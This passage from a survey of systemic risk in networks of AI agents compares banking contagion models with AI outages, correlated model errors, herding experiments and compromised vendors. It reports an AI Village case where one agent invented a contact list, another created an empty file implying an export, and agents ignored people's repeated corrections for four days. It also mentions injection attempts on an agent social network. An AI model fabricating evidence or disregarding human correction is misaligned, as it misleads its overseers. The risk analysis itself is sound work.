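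Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that probability is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read the judgements of 15 open-weight models from their internal activations. The error correlation ρ averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time at ρ = 0.36 and 8.2% at ρ = 0.26, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping ρ at 0.36 would reduce the shared error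 rate further, to 6.8%. In the data, the shared error rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, but with a second type of classifier it was slightly higher across families. Differences in accuracy between pairs outweighed the benefit of mixing families.

A fleet split equally among nine unrelated providers can therefore have nine separate dependencies for outages but only about two for wrong judgements. The second number matters when agents face the same question, such as how to interpret a news report or whether to trust a web page. When they work on unrelated tasks, their mistakes can average out even if they all use the same model.

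Error correlations from ordinary conditions may also miss similarities that appear only under stress. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, model trading agents that first convert the state of the market into a set of internal features, called a representation, and then turn those features into a forecast. Two agents can weight the same features differently and so make different forecasts in calm markets. But if the features leave out a warning sign, both agents miss it. Qiu and Han prove that the distance between two agents' forecasts is at most

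C₁ × (difference in weights) + C₂ × (difference in representations),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. More similar representations lower this ceiling, but agents with different weights can still disagree.

Qiu and Han propose a simulation to separate the two effects. It compares two groups whose members' forecasts differ by the same amount on average, but one group has more similar representations. They expect the groups to behave alike in calm markets, and the group with more similar representations to trade in step and crash more often under stress. The paper describes the model and tests but reports no results, so this remains a hypothesis.

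### Four failures of shared components

An outage at Amazon Web Services in 2025 shows how a shared component can fail. On the night of 19 October, two automated programs interfered with each other and erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. According to Amazon's report, the database had errors for almost three hours. The system that starts new virtual servers relied on DynamoDB, and by the time the database returned, its backlog was too large for it to recover by itself. New servers failed to start for about eight more hours, and the delays then disrupted the equipment that distributes traffic. The event lasted over 14 hours, and Amazon's status page listed more than 140 affected services. The failure spread through Amazon's systems as a cascade and reached customers as a common shock. Most of the disruption came after engineers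 had repaired the original fault.

On 18 November, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file that the company uses to recognise automated traffic. When Cloudflare distributed the file across its network, it exceeded a limit in the software that handles requests, and the software failed. According to Cloudflare's report, the main disruption lasted a little over three hours and full recovery took almost six. Unrelated websites returned errors at the same time, without the failure spreading from one site to another. It did spread to some of Cloudflare's other products, including its login service. The report does not give the number of affected sites.

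A model provider can also fail without going offline. In August and early September, three faults at Anthropic lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers. One sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers with the wrong configuration. According to Anthropic's report, this affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one request misdirected. Anthropic took weeks to find and fix the faults, partly because they overlapped and affected users differently. A model of provider outages that allows only "working" and "down" would leave out this kind of event.

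The fourth incident spread from one customer to another. In September, a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud infected packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, which also distributes many MCP servers. It stole the credentials of developers who installed an infected package and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' own packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. The branching ratio here also depends on how many packages each victim has permission to change, so the number of packages that depend on a library measures only part of the risk.

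### What supervisors can and cannot see

Financial authorities have identified the same dangers but have little data on them. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, in *AI and systemic risk*, summarise a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system. They warn that a few AI providers can become single points of failure and, separately, that widespread use of similar models leads to correlated exposures. They ask authorities to find out more about how much the financial sector uses AI. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that data gaps and a lack of common definitions make it harder to monitor AI, including firms' dependence on outside providers.

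Some monitoring has begun. Stein developed the count of MCP tools partly through a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. In that count, the number of public servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The count can't show how much money agents move through these servers or whether banks rely on them.

Public information does not show which combination of model, cloud region, gateway and tools each agent depends on. Separate indices for each layer cannot fill this gap. Private contracts hide many of the links between layers, and security measures hide others. In Sohail's sample, 63 of the 76 responding servers required a login before listing their tools, so an outsider could not check what those tools did or which services they called. Public registries will become even less informative if agents start building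 their own tools as needed, which Stein considers possible.

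## Experiments on populations of AI agents

Researchers can build small populations of AI agents and record every interaction, whereas outsiders cannot see the full dependency network of agents in commercial use. These experiments test whether a mean-field average describes populations of language-model agents, which may not satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

### Groups that settle on one word

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a "naming game", in which agents try to agree on a word. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five encounters and knows nothing about the rest of the population.

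An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each of four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) was to choose each word given each memory. They checked that simulations based on these tables of probabilities agreed with actual games between the models, then used the tables to simulate much larger groups.

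In their mean-field theory, the share xₖ of agents with memory k changes at the rate

−xₖ + sum over i and j of xᵢ × xⱼ × Pₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The product xᵢ × xⱼ makes both simplifications at once. It assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, which is true in this game, and that the two agents' memories are independent.

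The theory works well for large groups. Above a critical size, every simulated group that reached agreement chose the same word, as the equation predicts. The theory also accounts for two word pairs on which large Llama groups failed to agree. But the critical size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, and chance can decide the outcome in groups below that size. For one word pair, GPT-4o groups of four increasing sizes chose the favoured word in 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs. The theory does not account for the other 2% of runs at the third size.

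However, large groups can be predictable without being diversified, because all the agents use the same word once the group has settled. If that word is harmful, adding agents makes the harm more certain. Testing one agent may not reveal which word the group will settle on. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

### Equations for agents with unequal links

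In the naming game, any agent can meet any other. Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, wrote equations for agents that answer a question together on an uneven network. Each agent sees different evidence and the answers of the agents linked to it, and its answer is correct, hallucinated (wrong) or "don't know". The equations average separately over agents with the same number of incoming links, much like the class averages for banks.

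In a version without "don't know", the long-run share of correct agents among those with l incoming links is

A / (A + B),

where A is the average probability that a hallucinating agent switches to the correct answer and B the probability of the reverse. Both depend on how many of the l neighbours are correct. The equations treat each neighbour as an independent draw, in which agents with many outgoing links count for more. They therefore correct for unevenness but keep the assumption of independence.

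Jain and colleagues tested the equations on 100 agents running Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, in a network grown by preferential attachment. At the start, 20% of the agents had supporting evidence, 30% had misleading evidence and the rest had irrelevant text. They fitted the equations to the first 150 interactions. Over ten runs, the correlation between the predicted and observed paths averaged 0.93, or 0.90 with a simpler formula for the agents' choices.

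Another of their experiments shows what such a fit can miss. A hundred Llama-3.1-8B agents answered questions about news events. On average, 59% ended up correct when they exchanged only answers, and 62% when they could also exchange up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of text. The reported spread around these averages, apparently one standard deviation, fell from 41 percentage points to 4. If all the agents or none had been correct in every case, the spread around an average of 59% would be 49 points, so many of the answer-only cases must have ended near one extreme or the other. The risk of a joint failure was therefore very different, although the averages were almost the same. On questions about facts that had changed since the model's training, the extra text helped less, and the spread stayed above 30 points.

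Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, give conditions under which a related equation for the overall shares of correct, hallucinating and uncertain agents becomes exact as the population grows. Whenever an agent updates, it must have at least a probability ε of ending in each state, and its probabilities must respond only weakly to the rest of the population. For example, if ε is 5% and a tenth of all agents switch from correct to hallucinating, none of another agent's probabilities may change by more than 1.5 percentage points. Under these conditions, the population approaches the same mix of states wherever it starts. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and agents that follow a majority closely would violate them.

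### Agents that build their own network

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let 100 agents of two types form links as they worked. In each trial, one agent sent another a persuasive message, and the recipient decided how many tokens, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning to devote to the connection. A mean-field equation tracks the share of all communication that each type sends and receives.

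The equation predicted the average of 50 simulations with a normalised squared error of 10% when the two types were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and 13% for a pair of Gemini models. The resulting networks were unequal. Larger models usually became more central than smaller ones, but agents told to explain answers became more central than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on the stronger model.

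The agents did not create all of this inequality. A central program chose which agents met, and it picked a type with probability

(past communication of that type + δ × its number of agents) / (all past communication + δ × the number of all agents),

where δ is a constant. A type that had already attracted more communication therefore appeared more often as a candidate for new links. The experiment shows that agents' choices can sustain an unequal network under such a rule. It does not show whether they would build one if they could search freely for partners.

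Two averages, one per type, were enough to predict how communication was divided, but the spread of errors depended on individual agents' positions in the network. Zhang and Krishnamurthy kept the finished networks fixed and used Gemini-3.5-Flash and 50 questions to track false answers through five rounds of messages. Hallucinations that started with central agents spread faster and further, while those that started at the edge often stayed there.

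### Twenty agents and two destinations

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) reports the clearest failure of a mean-field prediction. Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiment. Twenty agents running Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions on a line, numbered 0 to 15. A reward rose towards position 12, where it reached 12 × g. Agents received a control bonus γ, which represented oversight, only at position 0, the target. They also received a small reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours.

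The theory predicts that the population's average distance from the target is proportional to

V × g / γ,

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. A slightly larger bonus should therefore bring the population slightly closer. The formula applies only if the agents stay spread out, and Qian required V to be at least 5.31, a quarter of its value when agents are scattered evenly.

In all 72 runs, V stayed below that level, and its median was zero. The agents gathered in one place, and its location depended mainly on whether the bonus exceeded the peak reward. The table shows four of the nine settings, each with eight runs.

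| Control bonus | Peak reward | Average distance from the target | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 24 | 12.0 | 1.6 |

In the third setting, seven runs ended between 10 and 15 steps from the target, and one ended almost exactly on it. The runs differed only in their random draws. Agents within a run were close together, but the runs were far apart, and the average of 10.6 does not show that one run ended near the target. Eight runs are also too few to estimate how often the rarer outcome occurs, since one case in eight is compatible with a true probability anywhere from under 1% to about 50%.

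Qian calls the formula "retired, not falsified", because the agents never met the conditions it assumes. In two earlier tests with a much smaller model, the agents also failed to meet those conditions, but for other reasons. In one of those tests, they hardly responded to the rewards and stayed scattered.

This result gives operators reason to doubt that a small increase in oversight always produces a small increase in safety. Qian had also planned to compare small changes in the bonus and the reward, but the rule for judging the comparison gave no result because it relied on settings in which the agents stayed spread out, and there were no such settings. In the third setting, however, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 did not move the agents to the target, while cutting g from 0.7 to 0.2 did so in all eight runs.

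The experiment does not refute mean-field theory in general. The theories of Flint and colleagues and of Garnier and colleagues both allow a population to have two stable states, and such a theory might describe Qian's agents well. Some of the clustering was also built into the task. The agents could read the full table of rewards, so any agent maximising its own payoff would switch at about the point where the bonus exceeds the peak reward. The extra payment for joining neighbours also encouraged them to gather. Agents with different tasks or incomplete information might stay more spread out, but the experiment tested only twenty copies of one model in one game.

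### Popularity that feeds on itself

A larger experiment measured how much identical populations diverge when agents can see earlier agents' choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recommend songs from a list of 48 new ones. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. The study used 13 models and 168,480 agents, with a single model in each population.

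For each model, one group of 1,440 agents chose independently. Another 16 groups of 720 agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and in eight of these groups the list also put the most popular songs first. The groups never saw one another's choices.

When agents chose independently, two random halves of the group gave the songs almost the same shares of recommendations, as a mean-field description predicts. When agents could see the counts, groups with the same model and the same songs ended up with different hits. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal to independent agents did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when the list was in random order and for all 13 when it was sorted by popularity.

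The early agents act as hubs, although they are otherwise no different from the rest. The first agent's recommendations enter the counts that all 719 later agents see. If each agent gave equal weight to all its predecessors, the first agent's total influence would be about 7, compared with an average of 1. A list of models and tools would not reveal these hubs, because which agents become hubs depends only on the order in which they act.

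Hashemi and colleagues compared the results with those of Music Lab, a similar experiment with human listeners. Models without a separate reasoning stage were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were on average only slightly more unpredictable than people, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people with the sorted list. People's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but the agents' choices did not do so consistently. The comparison is rough because people listened to the songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and could sample as many as they liked.

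### Why errors grow in some groups and shrink in others

Unlike song recommendations, factual claims can be wrong, and experiments on how factual errors spread give mixed results. *From Spark to Fire* followed a single planted falsehood through teams of agents. Its equations keep every link between agents but treat the agents as independent. The fitted value of β, the probability that a message carrying the falsehood convinces its recipient, differs widely between network shapes.

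| Network | β | Final share of agents that adopt the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Star, with one central agent | 0.67 | 100% |
| Mesh, with many direct links | 0.37 | 98% |
| Chain of layers | 0.92 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 82% |

Here β varies with the network rather than being a fixed property of the agents, so an analyst could not measure it in one network and use it in another. In a single pass along three links, a falsehood would get through 78% of the time with the chain's β, but only 5% of the time with the mesh's. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent that hears from many others gives each message less weight.

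*From Spark to Fire* also derives a test that predicts a small error will grow at first if β times the network's spectral radius exceeds the rate at which agents drop the error. The spectral radius measures how strongly a network amplifies a signal that circulates through it repeatedly. In a chain where messages only move forward, nothing circulates, so the spectral radius is zero and the test predicts no amplification. It can therefore miss an error that spreads down a long chain because almost every agent trusts the one before and passes the error on.

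Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that hallucination decreased along chains of agents. They ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

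The two results can both be true because the studies measured different things. Jamshidi and colleagues scored all the claims in an answer, many of which a later agent could check or drop, while *From Spark to Fire* tracked one particular falsehood. The average score can fall even if an occasional false claim survives the whole chain.

The information that agents exchange also affects outcomes. Hashemi's agents saw only how many others had made each choice, not why. In Jain and colleagues' experiment with news questions, adding a short explanation to each answer removed most of the spread between outcomes. Unlike a count, an explanation gives the recipient something to check against its own evidence.

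Across the 13 models in the song experiment, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to herd less. But more capable models also tend to agree more often when they are wrong, as the previous section described. They could therefore make cascades rarer but common shocks more likely, and an experiment that measures only herding would not detect the second effect.

Testing Nagaraj and Lee's conjecture about stress would require repeating the same task in calm and stressful conditions, and none of these experiments does that.

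### The missing experiment

To test whether averaging over an uneven network hides cascade risk, researchers would need to place the same agents on an even network and an uneven one with the same average number of links, then record the full distribution of losses. None of the experiments above does all of this. The Flint, Hashemi and Qian studies measured variation between runs but did not compare even and uneven networks.

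The closest experiment is another by Jain and colleagues, which compared Erdős–Rényi networks with power-law ones. On average, correct answers spread better on the power-law networks, but Jain and colleagues do not report keeping the average number of links equal. Changing how uneven a network is can also change that average. In power-law networks like theirs, with 1 to 50 outgoing links per agent, raising the exponent from 2 to 3 removes many of the hubs but also halves the average number of links, from 2.8 to 1.4. Jain and colleagues also found that when they assigned evidence at random, outcomes varied more on power-law networks than on chains or trees. An uneven network might therefore do better on average and still have worse bad runs.

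A direct test could use 100 agents with the same model, instructions and tasks. In one network, each agent would exchange messages with four contacts. In a second network, 95 agents would have two contacts and five would have 42, which also averages four. In each run, experimenters would give a false claim to one randomly chosen agent and count how many agents act on it.

The banking models, when solved for very large networks, make opposite predictions for these two networks. Only the uneven network can have a large outbreak if a claim passes along each link with a fixed probability of 0.2, and only the even one can if agents adopt a claim once 18% of their contacts have. Real agents may follow neither rule exactly, since agents in the first section's experiment on simulated social networks responded to both the number and the fraction of their contacts who had adopted a claim.

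A second pair of tests could separate the effects of unevenness and shared dependence. On each network, the agents would either read separate documents or all read the same one, and each document would have a 5% chance of being corrupted. In every case, an average of five agents would receive bad information directly, so any difference in the worst runs would come from the network or the shared source.

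With 1,000 runs per version, the worst 5% would contain 50 runs, enough for a reasonable estimate of expected shortfall. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each run would still have a 37% chance of never appearing. At ten rounds per run, each version needs a million model calls. Qian paid $138.76 for about 43,000 calls, so one version would cost about $3,200 at that rate. Calls in which a hub reads 42 messages would cost more. If the task is simple enough to tabulate an agent's response to every situation, the method of Flint and colleagues could lower the cost, because the researchers could then simulate millions of runs without calling the model again.

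## Which parts of the banking model carry over to AI agents

Anyone who applies models of bank contagion to AI agents relies on four premises:

- An agent or service can fail much as a bank defaults.
- Relying on a service works like lending to a bank.
- Spare capacity and checking absorb failures as capital absorbs losses.
- Failures pass along the links between agents.

Darius and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about applying the banking model to AI agents. They write that the interaction structure of a financial collapse probably does not occur in any other domain, whereas pandemics and computer viruses may share a structure with each other.

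How well the banking model's premises hold for AI agents depends on the kind of failure. In an outage, a service stops responding. With a wrong output, it gives a false answer. In a compromise, an attacker controls what an agent or service does. Banks also have several channels of contagion, and *A Multiplex Network Hawkes Model for Systemic Risk Measurement* (2026) warns that merging them into one homogeneous network obscures what makes banks vulnerable.

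| Banking term | Outage | Wrong output | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The service stops | An agent passes on a false result | An attacker controls the agent |
| Credit exposure | Work that stops without the service | Decisions based on the result | Data and systems the agent can reach |
| Capital | Time the work can wait, working backups | Checks, other sources that can outvote the error | Narrow permissions, isolation |
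| Recovery rate | Share of delayed work that agents can still finish | Share of the harm that someone can undo | The same, but zero for stolen data |
| Contagion | One stopped service stops another | Other agents reuse the result | Malicious instructions or stolen passwords reach other agents |

Nagaraj and Lee calculate the recovery rate by multiplying the probability of detecting a harmful action in time by the probability of then repairing the damage. If an operator detects 80% of harmful actions in time and can repair the damage from half of those, the recovery rate is 40%.

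### Losses that do not divide

A bank that defaults on debts of 80 cannot directly cost its creditors more than 80. If it has forty equal creditors instead of four, each loses a tenth as much. Both the protective effect of diversification in Gai and Kapadia's model and the limit on contagion through loans depend on creditors dividing the loss in this way.

Each agent that receives a wrong output receives the whole error, however many agents share it. For example, a false exchange rate in a database is just as wrong for each agent whether it reaches four agents or forty. The total harm depends on what the agents do with the error, so it is not limited by the size of the original mistake.

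Agents can also make an error more convincing as they pass it on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace. An agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, running Claude Sonnet, to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

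An outage is closer to a bad loan because the loss is limited to the work that depends on the service. But the users don't split that loss either. If a provider is down for an hour, each customer loses the full hour.

### What takes the place of capital

Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital. A bank can use its capital against any loss, because its losses are all in money and can be recovered from later income. An agent's safeguards each protect against a narrower range of harms. For example, extra reviewers cannot restore a deleted database, and no reserve can undo the theft of data.

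Bank capital and automatic checks on agents' messages also respond differently to repeated failures. Each loss uses up some of a bank's capital, so losses from different borrowers add up. An automatic check works as well after rejecting a false message as it did before, but every further message is another chance for an error to get through. Suppose a check has a 90% chance of catching each false message, independently of the others. An agent that receives one false message from each of 2 contacts accepts at least one of them 19% of the time. With 42 such contacts, this rises to 99%. If the agent acted only on what a majority of its 42 contacts reported, at least 22 of them would have to be wrong to mislead it.

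An agent that checks each message separately fits an epidemic model, in which hubs spread failures. If the agent instead follows the majority, it fits a threshold model, in which hubs can block failures.

Banks report their capital, but operators seldom know how much bad input their agents can tolerate. Reid and colleagues recommend measuring this tolerance by feeding a system corrupted results, contradictory answers and delayed messages. They cite an experiment by Barrak in which a team of agents planned, carried out and criticised a task. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

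Wrong outputs also come in degrees, whereas most contagion models treat default as all or nothing. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) models agents that try to agree on a meeting time despite noise and delayed messages. It calculates how one agent's deviation from the group changes the risk of a large deviation by another. If the correlation between two agents' deviations is 0.5 and one agent is 3 standard deviations from the group average, the chance that the other is more than 2 standard deviations away rises from about 5% to 28%.

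This approach can capture a failure that builds up gradually, but it would not detect a fault in a model that all the agents share. It compares each agent with the group average, so if all the agents make the same mistake, every deviation is zero.

### Outages that end

In most contagion models, a bank that defaults stays in default. Many AI outages end within hours, and an agent may have enough stored data or other work to continue in the meantime. If several services fail at the same moment, the downtime of an agent that needs all of them is

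(longest downtime among those services) − (time its work can wait),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose a provider is down for nine hours and every agent can wait one hour before it goes down too. An agent that uses the provider directly is down for eight hours, an agent that relies on that agent is down for seven, and so on. The numbers match those in the ring of banks described earlier, where each bank absorbed 1 of the loss and passed on the rest. Eisenberg and Noe's method of following a shortfall from bank to bank therefore has a close equivalent for outages, with time in place of money. But a hundred agents that use the provider directly would each be down for eight hours, whereas a hundred creditors would share the loss.

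The calculation also assumes that agents resume work as soon as the service returns. In the Amazon outage of October 2025, a backlog and further faults kept the disruption going long after the failed database had recovered. A backlog can therefore lengthen an outage as it spreads, counteracting the buffers that shorten it.

### Backups and load transfer

Relationships between banks tend to last, as in the stable core of the German network, but an agent can switch to another model provider in seconds. A hub may therefore seem harmless if all its users have a backup.

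But the backup has to handle the extra work. If a provider with a share S of all requests fails and its users move to the others in proportion to their size, the load on each surviving provider rises by

S / (1 − S).

A provider with 10% of requests adds 11% to the others' load, one with 25% adds 33%, and one with 50% doubles it.

The 23-provider fleet from the section on common shocks illustrates the effect on tail risk. In its unequal version, three providers have shares of 50%, 20% and 10%, and the other twenty have 1% each. Each provider is down on 1% of days, independently of the others. Suppose every provider can handle 30% more than its usual load and every agent can switch at once. An overloaded provider may fail completely, or it may refuse the excess requests and keep serving the rest. The table gives the average loss on the worst 5% of days.

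| Providers | No switching | Switching, overloaded providers fail | Switching, overloaded providers refuse the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 equal | 6.4% | practically zero | practically zero |
| Unequal | 17% | 20% | 7% |

With equal providers, backups almost eliminate the risk, because six providers would have to fail on the same day to overload the rest. With unequal providers, an outage at the largest one overloads all the others. If they then fail, the whole fleet stops instead of half of it. The average daily loss is still about 1%, as it was without switching, so the average doesn't show that the worst days have become worse. An analyst who treated the providers as equal would conclude that backups had solved the problem.

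A surge of requests after a provider fails most closely resembles a fire sale in banking, because both can harm a provider or bank that has no direct link to the one that failed.

Demand alone can overload an AI service. OpenAI's *Issues with new sign ups* describes how a surge in demand after a feature launch overloaded the company's account services and made ChatGPT intermittently unavailable. To reduce the load, OpenAI turned away some demand by temporarily restricting access in some regions.

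Users who leave one provider can also add to the demand on another. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reports that Claude went down during a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, though users were leaving ChatGPT because of a boycott rather than an outage. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reports that searches for alternatives surged when an OpenAI outage of more than ten hours disrupted ChatGPT and the interfaces that other applications use.

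It is harder to show that one outage caused another. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes a ChatGPT outage during which Claude also failed and the search service Perplexity reported that a surge of requests had exceeded its capacity. The timing fits load transfer, but the report does not establish where the requests came from. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once on 3 September 2026. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the companies identified no common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence or may have come from a hidden shared dependency. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that users moving from Claude had caused ChatGPT's failure.

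Whatever the cause, that day undermines the assumption that different providers fail independently. An operator using Claude as a backup for ChatGPT would have had access to neither.

Automatic switching could also create instability without an outage. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all move to the cheapest seller, which raises its price in response to the demand, so they all move to the next one. They suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. Agents could similarly be made to switch model providers at different times, so that a provider has time to add capacity or refuse some requests.

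### Protected hubs and attractive targets

A large provider can spend more on security and reliability than a small one, so it may be less likely to fail. This matters because, in Caccioli and colleagues' simulations, networks with uneven connections were safer than those with even connections unless the best-connected bank failed first.

Attackers don't choose targets at random. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into a provider used by 5,000 agents and a 20% chance of breaking into one used by 100. The expected number of compromised agents is 50 for the large provider and 20 for the small one, so the large provider is the better target even though an attack on it is much less likely to succeed. Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result for a fleet built on one model. If the attacker's gain grows in proportion to the fleet but the cost of an attack doesn't, systemic risk rises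 with the size of the fleet.

Better protection at the hub may therefore be enough to make an uneven network safer against accidental failures. Under deliberate attack, the hub's protection has to improve at least in proportion to its number of users just to keep the attacker's expected gain from rising.

### Common shocks or contagion?

Most of the AI incidents described earlier hit many customers at once, without spreading from one customer to another. The models that banks use for loan portfolios describe such events better than contagion models. Reid and colleagues' interviews with companies support this view. As of mid-2026, organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The exceptions included coding agents that hand parts of a task to other agents, and office agents that interact through shared documents and calendars.

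If agents rarely affect one another, the branching ratio is low and a portfolio model covers most of the risk. But a portfolio model would have missed the spread of Shai-Hulud, a program that used each victim's credentials to infect more software packages. Malicious instructions could spread among agents in a similar way. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant such instructions in posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That count doesn't show how many agents obeyed, so it can't be used to estimate the branching ratio.

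Agents that check one another's work may stop some errors, but less reliably if they share a model. Even different models make some of the same mistakes. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the error correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured imply that the second model catches only a little over half of the false claims the first one accepted. It would catch 80% if their errors were independent.

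In the AI Village case, the invented list spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies. The empty file misled all of them because they took its existence as evidence. A record of who created the file and on what basis would have helped more than another model's opinion.

### Agents from different organisations

Reid and colleagues organise their framework by who controls the agents. One organisation may run them all, several organisations may accept common rules, or agents may interact with unknown parties on the open internet. Whether anyone can observe and repair a dependency depends on the arrangement.

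An organisation that runs all its own agents knows which ones share a model and can change that. When agents from several organisations interact, they may share a model by accident, and none of the organisations can tell unless their agreement requires disclosure. Each organisation's logs cover only its own systems, so nobody can trace an error from start to finish. On the open internet, an infection can pass between agents that never communicate, through a tool from a public registry that both use.

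The recovery rate is also lower when an error crosses from one organisation to another. An agent that places a wrong order inside its own company can usually cancel it. Once a supplier has accepted the order and shipped the goods, the buyer needs the supplier's cooperation or a legal remedy to reverse the order. Reid and colleagues propose a waiting period before such transactions become final, to give people time to intervene. Their framework lists failures and possible controls but does not estimate how often the failures occur.

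### A compromised vendor in a network of banks

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) uses entirely synthetic data to simulate an attack on one of 60 AI vendors that serve 220 banks. The largest vendor serves 194 banks, while the median vendor serves 32.

The attack spreads in four steps:

- Each day, an infected vendor has a 10% chance of infecting any other vendor with which it shares a customer, and an 18% chance of recovering.
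- While a vendor is infected, it can raise the "impairment" of the banks it serves, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A bank whose impairment reaches 0.4 imposes a loss on its counterparties. The loss is 55% of their exposure to it, multiplied by its impairment.
- A bank defaults when the losses it receives exceed 94% of its capital.

| Vendor attacked first | Infected vendors at the peak | Impaired banks at the peak | Bank defaults | Loss, billions of dollars |
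|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly critical | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 |
| Moderately critical | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | 194 |
| Minor | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over repeated runs, an attack on a highly critical vendor impairs 1.8 times as many banks as one on a moderately critical vendor, but causes almost six times as many defaults and eight times the loss. Leytes explains that the most critical vendors tend to serve more of the largest banks, whose defaults spread further.

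Attacking ten minor vendors at once impaired about 27 banks and caused almost no loss. Leytes concludes that the concentration of vendors, not their number, drives the worst outcomes. But the comparison does not isolate concentration, because the ten vendors together may serve fewer banks than the large one.

Leytes also summarises the spread between vendors in a single number. The average vendor shares customers with 41 others, which gives a branching ratio of 0.10 × 41/0.18, or about 22.8. This is a homogeneous mean-field calculation, since it gives every vendor the average number of links. Attacks on minor vendors infected only 6 vendors at the peak, on average, even though a ratio of 22.8 suggests that almost any infection will reach most vendors.

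Leytes's synthetic market may not be concentrated enough. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) reports that the top three model providers had a 44% share at British financial firms, up from 18% in 2022. In Leytes's network, the three largest vendors together have at most 24% of the links to banks. The two measures differ, but they suggest that a real hub could matter more than the simulated one.

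Other assumptions probably exaggerate the damage. A bank with an impairment of 0.4 costs its counterparties 22% of their exposure even if it is solvent and repays all its debts. The algorithm has no step that lowers a bank's impairment after its vendors recover. Leytes treats outages, corrupted models and stolen data as the same kind of impairment, but lasting impairment fits a model that has approved bad loans for weeks better than a service that was down for an afternoon. Leytes acknowledges that attacks move between vendors through shared code and login systems as well as shared customers.

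### Which results apply to each kind of failure

Loan portfolio models apply almost directly to outages, with providers replacing the shared economic factors. Eisenberg and Noe's method must be changed to measure time instead of money and to assign the full downtime to every user. Measures of network resilience matter only where an outage lasts longer than the agents can wait. Glasserman and Young's limit on contagion does not apply, because downtime is not divided among users and a backlog can extend it. A model of outages must also include load transfer, which a network of loans does not represent.

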